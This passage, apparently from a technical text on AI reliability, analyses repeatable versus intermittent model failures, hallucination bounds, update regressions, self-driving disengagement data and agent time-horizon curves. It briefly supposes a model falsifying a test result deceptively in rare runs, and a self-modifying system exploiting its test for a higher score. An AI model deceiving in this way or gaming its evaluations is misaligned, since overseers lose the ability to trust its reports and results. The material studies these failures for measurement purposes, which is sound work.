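In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) usually sampled a fixed model at least 30 times per question. They divided its error into squared bias, the part due to its average answer being wrong, and variance, the part due to its answers differing. They call the share due to variance "error-incoherence". When each run either passes or fails, and *p* is the chance of failing a given question, squared bias is *p*², variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and their sum is *p*. Error-incoherence is then E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/E[*p*], which is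 the chance that a failed run would succeed if repeated. It is 0 for a system that always fails the same tenth of its tasks and 0.9 for one that fails each task one time in ten.

The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In all of them, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among answers to the same question, the longer half were much more incoherent than the shorter half, with similar accuracy. In larger models, errors were less incoherent on easy questions and, though this result was noisier, more incoherent on the hardest ones.

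The result for reasoning length is stronger than the result for model size. If every *p* halves, a failed run becomes half as likely to fail again, so incoherence rises because the model fails less. Larger models made fewer errors on the hard questions, which could account for some of their higher incoherence. Questions with longer reasoning had more errors, so this effect would have worked against the finding for length. For the multiple-choice questions, the variance also includes the effect of changing the input, because each sample came with a different random set of worked examples.

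Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures on hard tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But variation between runs reveals little about what happens within a single run. If a model falsified a test result in one run out of 100, the failure would count almost entirely as variance, even if the model carried out the deception carefully from start to finish. Hägele and colleagues also point out that their tasks had well-specified goals, and that bias could dominate where developers train a model towards the wrong objective.

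Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, want developers to report success on all of *k* runs as standard. An experiment by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, provides this figure for two runs. Four leading models of late 2025 each answered 4,326 short factual questions. In one version of the test, a model answered twice, compared its two answers, and gave the first one only if they agreed. Correct answers in that version are therefore approximately those that the model got right both times. The published scores give these results:

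| Model | Right on a single answer | Right both times | Wrong on a single answer | Same wrong answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

If GPT-5 had been equally likely to get any question right, it would have answered only 24% of the questions correctly both times. It actually did so for 42%, which implies that about 70% of the variance came from differences between questions. That share was roughly half for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 and nearly 90% for Claude Opus 4.5. These shares are approximate because the models themselves judged whether their answers agreed.

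GPT-5 repeated its failures more often than its wrong answers. It was wrong on 44% of questions, but gave the same wrong answer twice on only 14%. It got at most another 7% wrong the first time and right the second. On the remaining 23% or more, it failed both times, but the second time it gave a different wrong answer or no answer.

### Repeatable failures and removable failures

Whether a failure repeats and whether anyone can remove it are separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

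A failure can be both repeatable and removable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the correct answer is 1. A related model trained to reason step by step spelled out the word and counted reliably.

A failure can be repeatable but not removable. For example, no model can reliably decrypt a message without the key if the key was random, secret, used only once and as long as the message. Every possible message of that length is equally consistent with the encrypted text, so further training cannot help.

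A failure can be intermittent and still be removable. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's AI agent that approves a refund in three of five attempts and refuses it in the other two. The airline could remove the inconsistency by having ordinary code apply its refund rules.

Some intermittent failures cannot be removed. For example, an agent may need a page from another company's website that is down 1% of the time. If no copy exists elsewhere and the task cannot wait, the agent will fail in about 1% of runs, however well its developers train it. Like any minimum failure rate, this one depends on which fixes are available.

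A very rare failure can still have a cause in the model. Suppose a model deletes the wrong file in one run out of 1,000. That probability depends on its weights (the trained numbers that determine its token scores), its sampling settings and how people use it, and stays the same until one of these changes. At a million runs a day, about 1,000 users lose a file each day. Training that made the deletion ten times less likely would save about 900 of those files, though nobody could tell which runs would otherwise have failed. As with the race condition in the online shop, developers can change the cause even though they can't predict when the failure will occur. Testers could easily miss it, since they would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

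Combining several answers can also reduce intermittent errors without training. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from the model o4-mini, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. The bias did not change, so the model's consistent errors remained. They note that averaging answers is often impractical for agents, whose actions may be impossible to undo.

### Why some false answers follow from training and scoring

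A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations are a predictable result of how developers train and score models. They give a separate explanation for each of the two stages of training.

The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict text from a very large collection. Let *V* be the set of valid statements the model might produce and *E* the set of plausible errors, which is usually much larger. Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a test of validity by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. They apply this test to an equal mixture of statements from the training text and random errors, and prove that

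error rate ≥ 2 × (share misclassified) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the test with what the model writes. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the mixture. If the test wrongly accepts an error, the model must produce it with probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice its share of the mixture. If the test wrongly rejects valid statements, the model has given them too little probability. Unless the model is poorly calibrated, the missing probability must lie mostly on other low-rated statements, nearly all of which are false. The term δ measures this miscalibration as the gap between how often high-rated statements appear in the model's output and in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

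The result matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model cannot work out a birthday it has never seen, so its error rate depends on how many such facts are missing from its training data. The number of facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how many are missing, just as the number of failure types seen once gave an estimate of the rate of unseen ones. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of this theorem that did not account for questions or "I don't know" answers.

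The exact bound is weaker when there are few training examples. For *N* examples, it subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* and a small term that depends on the number of possible wrong answers. For birthdays, the guaranteed minimum falls from 20% to about 8% with a million examples, and to about 18% with 100 million.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but most tests favor guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose models that guess.

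In the two-answer experiment, checking for agreement cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% but also reduced its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a ranking by accuracy would favor GPT-5 without the check. If a wrong answer loses one point, the check raises the average score from 0.05 to 0.28. More generally, if a wrong answer loses *L* points, a guess is worthwhile only when its chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question.

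This is good evidence that common scoring methods discourage a useful fix, but it does not measure how much of today's hallucination those methods caused. Telling models the penalty is also not enough. When wrong answers lost three or nine points and the penalty was stated in the question, all four models scored below zero without the agreement check, so they would have done better by never answering.

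*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that scoring makes hallucination worse but argues that fundamental limits make some of it inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is inevitable only for models straight from pretraining. A program that looked up a fixed list of answers and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise says that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, although they will never answer every question correctly. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. Abstaining can remove the failure if the requirement is to avoid false statements, but no training will help a model give the right birthday when nobody has recorded the date.

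*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adds that wrong answers need not be random guesses, because models also reproduce common human misconceptions. These errors are more likely to be the same each time, so an agreement check would miss them. Kalai and colleagues recognise the copying of errors from training data as a separate cause of wrong answers. They acknowledge that their bound does not explain invented book and article references, since real references usually appear many times in training data. They suspect that models store such facts poorly.

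Developers can train a model to abstain or add abstention after training. *I-CALM* (2026) describes a method that encourages a finished model to abstain when its confidence is low, without changing its weights.

### How safety standards class these failures

Under IEC 61508, the safety standard discussed earlier, a language model's wrong answer is best classed as a systematic failure, because its cause lies in the design or training. This label is awkward for an input that fails one time in ten, but it is just as awkward for intermittent bugs in ordinary software. The hardware that runs the model can also fail at random. Hong and colleagues distinguish lasting hardware faults from transient ones, such as a flipped bit in memory. A transient fault could produce the same wrong answer as bad training, but it would be classed as a random failure.

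Car makers use a further category, covered by ISO 21448, for hazards that arise "even when all components function as designed", as Rabanser and colleagues put it. For example, conditions may exceed a sensor's limits. A trained model's failure in an unfamiliar situation fits this description well, whether or not it happens every time.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, gives guidance on using AI in safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can apply existing safety standards to the first class, need additional methods for the second, and have no known adequate methods for the third. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is intended to turn this guidance into requirements. The classification depends on what developers can demonstrate about a technology, so a model with repeatable failures and one with intermittent failures may fall into the same class.

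Repeatability affects how much testing a safety claim needs. Suppose a safety function may fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Testing about 30,000 different inputs drawn at random from real use, without a failure, would support that claim with 95% confidence. A team might instead run 3,000 such inputs ten times each, also without a failure. If the system is equally likely to fail on every input, all 30,000 runs count as evidence. But if it always fails on certain inputs and never on others, the repeats add nothing, and the test supports a limit of only one failure in 1,000. Both calculations need inputs that represent real use. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet specify such inputs for general-purpose agents, which may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that their designers did not list.

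## Judging whether an AI update removed a defect

A programmer who corrects the invoicing program's tax rule changes a few lines of code. The program handles orders that never reach those lines exactly as it did before. Developers of an AI system rarely have such lines to edit. They retrain the model, reword its instructions or add a filter, any of which can change how the system behaves on inputs unrelated to the failure.

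Retraining adjusts a model's weights, which the model uses for every answer. A system prompt, the standing text that developers place before each user's message, can also affect the score of every token, so a new sentence about baggage can alter an answer about visas. A filter doesn't change the model and can only block or replace its outputs, but it checks all of them and may block good ones.

### Three checks

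Suppose an airline's AI assistant often misquotes the baggage allowance for trips with a connecting flight. Developers collect 40 complaints and retrain the model on the correct answers. They then run the old and new versions on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Old version fails | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| 40 reported cases | 31 | 2 |
| 200 new questions about connecting flights | 90 | 62 |
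| 1,000 fresh questions about other subjects | 70 | 55 |

If the update removed the defect, the reported cases should stop failing. The old version also has to answer them again, as in any replay of saved failures, and here it gets nine of the 40 right. Measured against the 31 it gets wrong again, the update seems to have removed 94% of the failures. But the model may simply have learned the answers to those 40 questions.

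If the update removed the defect, unseen cases of the same kind should also stop failing. Failures on the new questions about connecting flights fell by only 31%, which is the better estimate of the update's fix effectiveness. These questions should not copy the wording of the complaints, or they will mostly test whether the model memorized the complaints.

The update should not make other cases worse. A filter that blocked every question about baggage would pass the first two checks if the testers counted only wrong answers as failures. Customers with simple trips would then no longer get the correct answers they used to get.

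Waymo's school bus recall shows how hard the second check can be. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes driverless cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covered software released from 20 August 2025 until a new version came out on 5 November.

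School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more violations by 20 November. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test, and two or three further violations followed. The National Transportation Safety Board is examining incidents from 12 and 14 January 2026.

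In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing it. The continuing violations are good evidence that the update did not eliminate this kind of failure. The fact that most of them came after the fix adds little, because the faulty releases were in use for 11 weeks and the inquiry opened a year after the fix. If the amount of driving stayed constant, about 70% of the incidents would come after the fix even if it had halved their rate.

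Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The most useful measure of exposure would be how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus before and after each update.

### Comparing two versions on the same inputs

In the airline's third check, the new version failed on 55 of the 1,000 questions and the old one on 70. Both versions answered the same questions, so an analyst can compare them question by question instead of treating the results as coming from two separate sets of questions, which would give a p-value of 17%. The old version failed and the new one succeeded on 40 questions, and the reverse happened on 25.

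McNemar's test uses only these 65 questions, because the rest do not favour either version. If the update made no difference, each change was equally likely to go either way. The statistic is

(40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 3.5

which gives a p-value of about 6%. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which uses the test to compare ways of detecting AI-written text, applies a small correction when at least 25 results differ and exact binomial probabilities when fewer do. With the correction, the statistic is 3.0 and the p-value 8%.

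For the third check, the range of plausible effects matters more than the p-value. The 95% range runs from about 31 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 questions, so a large overall increase in failures is unlikely. The 25 new failures could still matter if they are more serious than the 40 that disappeared.

Random failure alone could explain why 40 questions stopped failing after the airline's update and 25 started, even if the update repaired and broke nothing. If every question failed at random 5% of the time, two runs of the same version would produce about 48 questions that failed only in the first run (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) and about 48 that failed only in the second. Both numbers are larger than the changes the airline saw.

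McNemar's test remains valid for the overall difference, because random variation is equally likely to help either version. But it cannot show how many questions the update affected. For that, the developers must also compare two runs of the old version, and preferably two runs of the new version.

Suppose that in each of these comparisons, 20 failures disappear in the second run and 20 new ones appear. Chance would then account for about 20 of the 40 improvements and 20 of the 25 new failures. The simplest explanation is that the update fixed failures on about 20 questions and introduced failures on about five.

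This calculation works more generally. Let *p* be a question's failure probability under the old version and *q* its failure probability under the new one. Then

average of (*p* − *q*)² = *D* − (*D*₁ + *D*₂)/2

where *D* is the share of questions on which the two versions give different results, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the shares on which two runs of the old version and two runs of the new version differ. Here the result is 0.065 − 0.040, or 0.025. This could mean 25 questions that changed completely, or 100 whose failure probability moved by half. With one pair of runs for each comparison, the estimate of 25 has a standard error of roughly 9. Running the 65 changed questions several more times on both versions would show which ones the update had affected.

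Repeated runs also help the overall comparison detect smaller differences. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that variation between runs usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On a test of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one run per problem could detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many runs lowered this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. More runs cannot correct for a poor choice of questions, so a team that omits visa questions will not learn whether the update made the answers to them worse.

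### Regressions after updates

A negative flip is an input that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for negative flips in six updates of openly available models. Every update produced them, even though each raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 percentage points.

One example is a word problem about a teacher who gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. The old model correctly answered $7,425, but the new one answered $2,925, the total if the five weekday classes were taught on only one weekday.

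On one programming test, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 of the problems used in the comparison, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those solved problems. Each update therefore lost at least 8% of the earlier successes. The sample is small, and each version answered each problem only once, at a temperature of zero, so some of the new failures may come from a slight change in the probabilities of two nearly equal options.

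Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would get worse. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was the best predictor. On programming tasks, measures of how much the update had changed the model's probabilities helped more often, but no measure worked best everywhere. They then sent the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old version. Doing so also loses some of the new version's improvements, and only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

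Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested two of the same updates with ten runs on each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, average accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but by Cacioli's criterion accuracy improved on 306 questions and worsened on 254. On half of the questions that changed, accuracy shifted by at least 90 percentage points, far more than chance would normally produce in ten runs. Qwen 3 did better in economics, physics and psychology but worse in law, so a law firm could have lost accuracy by upgrading despite the higher average.

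The smaller changes Cacioli reports are less convincing because the criterion uses a single noise level for all questions, including the many that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. If an unchanged model gets a question right half the time, two sets of ten runs on that question would differ enough to count as a "reliable" change in about half of such comparisons.

This weakens the results for the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, where the changes were smaller. Cacioli also found that a single run of each Llama version missed 42% of the changes found with repeated runs, and that repeated runs did not confirm 25% of the changes the single runs flagged. The same problem makes these percentages uncertain, but the case for repeated runs is sound.

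Both studies tested models with 7 to 9 billion weights, much smaller than today's leading systems. The rates may differ in larger models, but those models also use shared weights, so developers have no reason to assume that a higher average means no losses.

An update meant to fix one fault can cause a related one. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes two situations. In one, the model answers correctly and the user objects without offering new information, so the model should keep its answer. In the other, the model answers incorrectly and the user supplies relevant evidence, so the model should change its answer. Training a model to resist objections can make it worse at accepting evidence. A test that included only baseless objections would miss this harm, and the update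 would look completely successful.

Developers can also design an update to limit the harm it can do. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that lets a finished model decline to answer questions about images. The method either keeps the model's original answer or replaces it with an abstention, so it cannot introduce a new wrong answer, though it can remove a correct one. The developers set the threshold for abstaining by measuring how many correct answers the model loses on held-out images. Such a filter is easier to check than retraining because it can do harm only by removing correct answers.

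### Self-driving cars in California

The best-known public failure records for an AI system come from road tests in California. Companies had to report every disengagement, which the *California Code of Regulations* defined as switching off a test car's automated mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required it. Analysts have counted disengagements as failures and miles driven as exposure, while the companies kept updating their software.

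*Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* (Merkel, 2018) fitted growth models to Waymo's first 1.4 million miles in the programme and Cruise's first 141,000. For both companies, the Musa-Okumoto curve stayed within about 2.5 disengagements of the running total on average. When fitted to only the first two-thirds of the months, it predicted too few later disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, though neither forecast was far off. As with vulnerability counts, a close fit to a running total is weak evidence for a model, and although the forecasts are a better test, there were only two of them.

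*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) used the exact dates of disengagements, which companies began reporting in December 2017. Over the next two years, four companies with extensive testing reported 479 disengagements. The researchers modelled each car's daily rate as its mileage that day multiplied by a per-mile rate shared by all the company's cars. They estimated that Waymo's rate fell from nearly 0.1 to about 0.05 per 1,000 miles and Cruise's from 0.2 to about 0.05, while Zoox's stayed at about 0.6.

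Pony AI's disengagement rate seemed to fall a hundredfold, from 10 to 0.1 per 1,000 miles. However, all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about 10 miles a day. The model showed no significant differences between cars, but its steep curve may have hidden them if the cars with higher disengagement rates did most of their driving early. The early rate is therefore a poor starting point for measuring the company's progress.

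Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same 479 events by month. For each company, the expected number of disengagements in month *t* is

e^(α + β*t*) × miles driven that month

so β is the monthly slope of the logarithm of the rate. They also corrected for overdispersion by multiplying each standard error by √φ, where φ is again the ratio of the variance to the mean. The last column of the table converts their slopes into yearly changes, with 95% ranges.

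| Company | Events | Per 1,000 miles | φ | Slope β | Corrected standard error | Change in rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −22% (−47% to +13%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −58% (−68% to −44%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −83% (−94% to −53%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.008 | 0.023 | +10% (−36% to +89%) |

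Waymo had the most disengagements of the companies compared but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove nearly 28 times as far as Zoox.

Correcting for extra variation changes the conclusion about Waymo the most. It raises the standard error from 0.011 to 0.016 and the p-value from about 6% to about 19%, so a decline that looked almost significant no longer does. Cruise and Pony AI still show clear declines, while Zoox's rate is flat but very uncertain.

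Pan and colleagues reasonably advise monitoring Waymo further instead of reporting progress. Their result does not contradict the earlier estimate that Waymo's rate halved, because halving over two years corresponds to a slope of −0.029, which is well within the 95% range. But the record is also consistent with no improvement.

### Other reasons for fewer disengagements

Hong, Min and colleagues interpret a falling rate as an improvement in the technology. Their data did not include driving speed or whether a car was on a busy street or a freeway, so they could not rule out a change in routes. Moving to easier roads would lower the rate even if nothing had been fixed, and if the cars moved to harder roads as they improved, the rate would not show the improvement. Merkel notes that Waymo was moving much of its road testing to Arizona, where companies did not have to report disengagements.

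The human test driver also affects the number of disengagements. Some disengagements begin with a warning from the car, but others depend on the driver's judgement. A cautious driver may take over when the car would have coped, and an inattentive one may miss a real danger. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator, partly for this reason. Drivers who learn to trust the car may wait longer before intervening, even if its software has not changed. Merkel points out that companies could tell drivers not to disengage in marginal situations if regulators made the rate a condition of approval.

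Crashes are less open to this kind of influence, but they are rare and other drivers cause many of them. Merkel cites an analysis of Waymo's record up to 2017 in which crashes rose in proportion to distance driven, so the crash rate showed no sign of the decline seen in disengagements. This could mean that the fall in disengagements overstated the progress, or that improving the car could not have prevented most of the crashes.

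Reporting rules can change too. Under California's 2026 rules, companies report a test driver's takeover only if it responds to a malfunction or loss of performance that stops the system from driving reliably. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old rule also covered precautionary and routine takeovers. The new definition is closer to what a reliability analyst would call a failure, but combining the old and new records would probably show a sharp drop in reported takeovers on the day the rules changed.

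Engineers can avoid most of these problems by replaying recorded drives with both the old and new software. However, other road users in a recording do not react if the new software brakes earlier or chooses another lane.

### Updates as repairs in a growth model

Pan and colleagues propose treating retraining, policy changes and tighter controls as repairs, so that engineers can apply growth models to AI systems. The process broadly fits these models, since engineers observe failures, change the system in response and put it back into use. The Musa-Okumoto model also assumes an endless supply of ever rarer defects, which seems a plausible description of the odd situations a car can encounter on the road.

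A growth model also has the practical advantage of combining evidence from many updates. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month in the two years that Pan and colleagues studied. If it had released new software every month, each version would have produced so few disengagements that even an update that halved the rate would usually have gone unnoticed. A curve fitted to all 24 months at least gives a range for the overall trend.

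The main objection to growth models is that most assume a fix removes one defect and leaves the others unchanged. In the airline example, the update corrected the answers to about 20 questions but made the answers to about five others wrong. A growth model would treat later failures on those five as evidence of old, newly discovered defects. It would then overestimate how many defects the system had at the start, and the developers would not learn that their update had caused the failures.

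Even what counts as a defect may be unclear. The assistant's wrong answers about connecting flights might come from one gap in its training or from hundreds of separate weak associations. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies several growth models to Waymo's disengagements and argues that outsiders can't choose the right model in advance because they know too little about how such a system learns. It instead checks each model's predictions against later data, which is sensible for forecasting but does not show what the updates did.

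The Littlewood-Verrall model is a better starting point than most because it draws a new failure rate after every fix and allows the rate to rise. But it assumes a change after each failure, whereas an AI developer may collect thousands of failures before releasing one update. A more direct method is to estimate a separate rate for each version, without requiring the rate to fall. Pan and colleagues recommend recording the model version, data and tools with each failure so that engineers can compare rates before and after a change. The California reports gave the date, place and cause of each disengagement but not the software version, so outsiders could not check whether the rate fell after an update.

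Growth models are therefore reasonable for planning how much more testing a project may need, if their forecasts have been accurate so far. An update should count as a repair only if it passes the three checks on questions the developers kept out of training. Pan and colleagues ask for the same caution with systems that modify themselves, since a higher score may mean only that the system has found a way to exploit the test. They want each change saved as a separate version and tested independently, with a person approving any that could have serious consequences.

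## Reading failure across longer AI tasks and repeated attempts

AI agents fail more often on longer tasks, and their success rates at different task lengths can be read as failure data, with length as the exposure. Most of the data come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. They defined an agent's 50% time horizon as the time people take to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

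### A constant failure rate per minute

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The minutes are those a person would need, not the agent's own running time. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

where *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive isotope. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks should succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

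This would happen if a long task were a chain of steps and the agent had to get every one right. An agent that completes each ten-minute step with probability 89% completes six in a row about half the time. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks have this structure and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. It would also explain why an agent that can do a day's work half the time can't do two days' work as reliably, since it would finish both days only a quarter of the time.

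Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. These curves matched some agents better than METR's own and others worse, but they have one adjustable parameter instead of two. An exponential curve also implies that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord called these results suggestive and asked for a formal test.

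The human results did not fit the constant-rate model. People succeeded on about half of the 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour ones. Ord's essay gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6%, but that is the prediction for six hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the correct prediction is 0.4%, and people departed from the model by much more than Ord thought.

### A hazard that falls with length

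Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with the Weibull distribution, in which

*S*(*t*) = e^(−(λ*t*)^κ)

The parameter λ sets the overall failure rate, and κ sets how the hazard changes with task length. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. The table compares three success curves that all pass through 50% at one hour.

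| Task length | κ = 1 (constant rate) | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A lower κ therefore helps on long tasks and hurts on short ones.

In a reply, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that the hazard is probably not constant, because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a second parameter always improves the fit. Ord put the typical κ at about 0.6 and noted that it had barely changed as models improved.

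METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits about as well. Hamilton found the Weibull better for seven models and the log-logistic better for seven others. The choice doesn't affect the main finding, because the log-logistic hazard also falls with length once tasks are long enough, but it matters a great deal for short tasks. An agent with a one-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of 52 seconds under a constant failure rate and only 3 seconds with a κ of 0.6. Ord reports that the log-logistic gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at such high success rates would take more than 10,000 tasks.

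### Why the hazard can fall without repairs

The model's weights do not change during a task, so defect removal cannot explain the decline.

The curve also doesn't follow any single task through time, because the four-hour tasks are different tasks from the one-hour ones. The data show that agents complete more four-hour tasks than they would if each were four typical one-hour tasks in a row. They don't show models getting better over time within a task, as Hamilton describes them, or the hazard declining "as a task goes on", the wording in the title of Ord's reply.

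One possible reason is that some tasks are harder per minute than others, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote to the original essay. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and three hours on the other half. It succeeds on 46% of one-hour tasks. With a single constant hazard rate, it would succeed on 4% of four-hour tasks, but it actually succeeds on 20%, nearly all of them the easier kind. The hazard rate for all tasks together falls over time even though it is constant for each kind, as it did for Proschan's pooled air conditioners.

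The shape of the curve can never rule this explanation out. Every Weibull curve with κ below 1 is completely monotone, like the intensity curves in Miller's family of growth models, and some mixture of constant rates reproduces it exactly. METR's curve can arise in the same way. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it is close to

*S*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *t*/*T*₅₀)

This is exactly the average success rate if each task has a constant rate and those rates follow an exponential distribution across tasks.

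METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives direct evidence that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. It describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the agent failed at the same constant rate per minute on all these tasks, its chance of success on each would lie between 40% and 63%, and it would succeed on all six runs for fewer than 7% of tasks. Splitting the variance as before attributes roughly 60% to 80% of it to differences between tasks and the rest to differences between runs of the same task.

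A mixture this strong could produce the whole decline. It could even hide a hazard that rises during each task, just as pooling can hide wear in machines.

### Recovery from errors

Ord and Hamilton both suggest that people's lower κ may come from being better at correcting mistakes. An agent that fixes its own bugs can still finish the task, so it succeeds more often. But this does not by itself make the hazard fall with task length. Suppose an agent averages 0.69 potentially fatal errors an hour and repairs half of them, whatever the length of the task. The uncorrected errors still arrive at a constant rate, now half as high, so the half-life goes from one hour to two and κ stays at 1.

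Recovery lowers κ only if the agent repairs a larger share of its errors on longer tasks. This could happen if longer programming tasks include more tests that expose early mistakes, or if the agent comes to understand the code better as it works. The comparison with people is also less clear because the human curve pools people of different ability, which would lower κ even if each person failed at a constant rate.

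### How METR measures length

Errors in the recorded task lengths can also flatten the curve. Suppose the true failure rate is constant, with a half-life of one hour, but half of the tasks recorded as four hours long really take two hours and the other half take eight. The agent succeeds on 25% of the first group and 0.4% of the second, so its overall success rate is 13% instead of 6%. The same twofold errors in tasks recorded as one hour long would lower its success rate only from 50% to 48%.

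Such errors are likely because METR uses the geometric mean of successful people's times for most tasks and an expert's estimate for some. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend across models is much more reliable than the position of any one curve.

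METR leaves out failed human attempts when estimating task times, but this probably doesn't explain the low κ. People are likely to fail more often on longer tasks, so the method would understate the longest times most. Success would then appear to fall faster with task length than it does, which would raise the estimated κ.

Even if tasks were timed perfectly, the results might not follow a simple curve, because human minutes are an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A single κ averages over this flat stretch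 and the steeper ones on either side.

### When one error leads to another

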